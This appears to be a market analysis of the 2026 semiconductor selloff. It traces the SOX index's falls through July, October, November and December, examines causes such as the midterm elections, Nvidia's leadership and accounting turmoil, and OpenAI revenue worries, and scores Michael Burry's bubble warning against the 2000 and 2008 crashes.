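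Market Matters' *Philadelphia Semiconductor SOX Index* gives three explanations for the selling in late July: reports that Anthropic was developing its own AI chip, Chinese advances in chipmaking, and the worst day in 18 years for SK Hynix as investors unwound leveraged positions. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’* that South Korea's main index lost nearly 11% on July 28 and that the selling spread to US chip stocks. Forced selling is the most convincing explanation for the memory makers' losses. A chip designed by Anthropic might take sales from Nvidia, but it would still need memory.

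Some investors saw the fall as a chance to buy and put a record $6.13 billion into SOXX during July, according to Benzinga's *AI Trade’s Favorite Chip ETF Sees Record Inflows*. The SOX ended the month near 11,300 and was about 17% lower by December 4.

### October and the midterm elections

On October 6 the SOX closed within 10% of its record, and the Nasdaq-100 was at a new high. Five months after Burry's warning, both were above their May 8 levels.

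The SOX then fell for eight days in a row, losing 15.7%. This was its longest losing run since October 2008, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The S&P 500 lost only 1.6% between October 6 and 19. No single event accounts for the slide. The International Monetary Fund warned that month that AI-related assets could fall if investment or profits disappointed, but didn't say this was already happening. The cost of insuring technology companies' debt was at record levels, so worries about borrowing are a plausible cause, though the evidence is circumstantial.

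The SOX had its worst day of the year on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. Ehsan puts the loss at 12.25%. EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026) gives 11.48%, which may have been recorded before the close. Both figures are larger than the June 5 loss.

Most reports blamed the election. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026), investors feared that victorious Democrats would order pauses in data-center construction. The article also mentions heavy borrowing by technology companies and weak smartphone-chip sales at Qualcomm. The election only partly explains the timing, because investors already knew much of the result on November 4. The wider market had its best post-midterm rally in 44 years that day, according to Gioino's *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years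 lasted just one day* (2026), and chip stocks fell only 3.1%.

The recovery is also hard to reconcile with a lasting change in policy. By November 13 the SOX was 1.2% below its close on the day before the crash, even though the same politicians were still about to take office. Fear of construction pauses may have started the selling, but investors evidently decided within a week that they had overreacted.

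### Nvidia's chief executive and the November 20 fall

On November 12 Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned and that Colette Kress, its finance chief, would run the company until it found a successor. Nvidia's shares fell about 14% at one point that day but closed 4.3% lower, according to AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). The next day the SOX closed above 10,000. Huang's resignation did little immediate damage to the sector, though it may have made investors more nervous about what followed.

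On November 17 Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled. Three days later its shares fell 14% after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting. The SOX lost 10.73% that day, bringing its loss for the week to 17%.

The accounting reports are a good explanation for Nvidia's fall but a weaker one for the index's. Nvidia made up about 6% of SOXX and 17% of the similar fund SMH in early December. Even with the higher weight, its fall would have taken only 2.4 percentage points off an index:

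17% × 14% = 2.4 percentage points

AMD, Micron and Broadcom each fell more than 10% too, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). AMD fell even though it competes with Nvidia and could benefit from its troubles. Anthropic lost 8.5% on its second day of trading. Investors were selling almost anything connected to AI that day, whether or not the accounting news affected it.

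Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang on November 23, less than two weeks after his resignation, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The SOX lost another 7.88% the next day. The cause of that fall is not well documented, but Huang's return is unlikely to have caused it, since it removed some of the uncertainty about who would run the company.

The SOX fell 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November, its first consecutive monthly losses of more than 10% since 2008. In November, Nvidia fell 25% and the networking-chip maker Marvell fell 26%, while Broadcom lost less than 1%.

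### December 4: OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's late report

The SOX closed above 10,000 again on December 3, then fell 6.4% the next day. Either of two news stories may explain the drop. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled below its target, and the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report.

The evidence that worries about OpenAI caused the losses is stronger. SoftBank, an early OpenAI investor, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% during trading in Tokyo, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). AMD and Broadcom, which had agreements to supply OpenAI, fell about 8%. A problem with Nvidia's paperwork would not explain those losses. Oracle, another OpenAI supplier, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, Xinhua reported in *U.S.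 stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose more than 4% to a record, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). Investors seem to have worried more about OpenAI's ability to pay its suppliers than about customers losing interest in AI, which should have hurt Anthropic's shares too.

Economic news is an unlikely cause. Employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 85,000 to 90,000, but bond yields fell and more S&P 500 stocks rose than fell.

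Nvidia lost 7.8% that day. It later confirmed the delay, its first missed quarterly deadline since 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). The company said it had a material weakness, a flaw in its internal checks that could let a serious accounting error go unnoticed. It blamed senior managers for setting a poor example and failing to report relationships as its policies required.

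A company's accounts can be accurate even if its controls have a material weakness. According to *Nvidia Misses 10-Q Deadline* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia said its published figures needed no correction, though investors could no longer rely on its auditor's earlier opinion of its controls. The disclosure also doesn't support Burry's complaint about overstated profits, which concerns depreciation and share-based pay. Nvidia expected to file the overdue 10-Q by December 9.

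### Scoring the warning

Whether Burry's warning looks good depends on which date one starts from:

| Starting point | SOX | Change by December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 7,083 | +32% |
| April 24: Burry says he would sell chip stocks | about 10,430 | −10% |
| May 8: "the last months of the 1999-2000 bubble" | about 11,770 | −20% |
| June 2: Burry repeats the comparison with March 2000 | about 13,600 | −31% |
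| June 22: record close | 14,635 | −36% |
| October 6: the day Burry later compared with the dot-com peak | 13,218 | −29% |

Someone who sold chip stocks on any of the four dates linked to Burry was better off on December 4 than someone who held them. But most of the year's gain came before he first advised selling, and an investor who had held since January still had a large profit.

The result depends almost as much on the end date. Someone who sold on the May 8 warning had missed a 12% gain as of October 6 but had avoided a 29% loss as of November 20. The result changed by more than five percentage points between December 3 and December 4 alone. Readers who sold on May 8 could have bought back at a lower price in late July and again from mid-October.

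Other indexes fell much less. The Nasdaq-100's figures are approximate because they rely on its reported gain since late March and on a price quoted around the December 4 close.

| Index | Start of year to May 8 | May 8 to December 4 | Start of year to December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOX | +66% | −20% | +32% |
| Nasdaq-100 | about +16% | about −8% | about +6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +13% | −8% | +4% |
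| S&P 500 | +8.1% | −1.4% | +6.6% |

Burry's advice about parabolic stocks held up better than his forecast of a "complete reversal" for the Nasdaq-100. If he meant that the index would lose all of its spring gain, it had to return to about 23,000. It fell from about 29,200 on May 8 to 26,900 on December 4, a little over a third of the way. By then the SOX had lost about half of its gain from the March low to May 8.

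A reader who moved money from chip stocks into an S&P 500 fund on May 8 avoided nearly all of the loss. Cash would have done slightly better, earning about 2% in interest over those seven months.

### Compared with 2000 and 2008

On December 4, 165 days after its record, the SOX was down 36%, considerably more than at the same stage in 2000. On August 22, 2000, 165 days after the March 10 peak, the SOX was roughly a fifth below its own peak, and the Nasdaq Composite had recovered from its spring crash to about 22% below its peak.

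On December 4, the Nasdaq-100 was about 12% below its October high. If it peaked on October 6, the same point after the dot-com peak was May 8, 2000, when the Nasdaq Composite was about 27% below its high.

Neither comparison helps much in predicting what comes next. In August 2000 the SOX showed a modest loss and a strong recovery, but it then collapsed and ended the year about 57% below its peak. A fall that is already deeper than at the same stage in 2000 could mean a worse crash, or that more of the decline is over.

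Back-to-back monthly losses of more than 10% are no better as a signal. The SOX had them in 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2008. After the 2000 losses, it lost more than half its remaining value before bottoming in October 2002. In 2008 it fell from 352.82 to 198.24 in three months but was back near 360 by the end of 2009.

### A bear market or a collapsing bubble

The SOX was clearly in a bear market, which is a fall of 20% or more from a peak. A bubble collapses when prices that were far above what expected profits justified lose that excess. A sector that was never in a bubble can still have a bear market because investors become too pessimistic or interest rates rise.

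The SOX also came close to the 40% fall that Greenwood and colleagues counted as a crash. It closed 43% below its record on November 20, but its largest loss between month-ends, a measure closer to the monthly returns in their data, was about 34%. July's 20.6% drop also resembles their crashes, most of which included a month that bad. But their definition, too, is based only on prices.

Chip companies' profits and sales still looked strong in early December. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion, in the quarter to late October. Marvell's rose 52%. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, a 12% increase.

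Falling prices and growing sales usually mean that investors are paying less for each dollar of expected profit. Bank of America put the SOX at 25.6 times expected profit in May. If profit forecasts had stayed the same since then, the multiple on December 4 would have been:

25.6 × 0.80 = 20.5

If earnings forecasts had risen by 10%, the forward price-to-earnings ratio would have been below 19. On those figures, chip stocks were cheaper relative to expected earnings in December than when Burry gave his warning, and an optimist could reasonably see a buying opportunity.

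The dot-com crash shows why growing sales don't settle the question. Cisco's revenue was 66% higher in the quarter to October 2000 than a year earlier, though its shares had peaked seven months before. Within two more quarters, revenue was lower than it had been a year earlier. The losses of 2026 will look like the first part of a bubble's collapse if chip makers' customers cut their orders in 2027, and more like an ordinary bear market in an unusually volatile industry if orders hold up.
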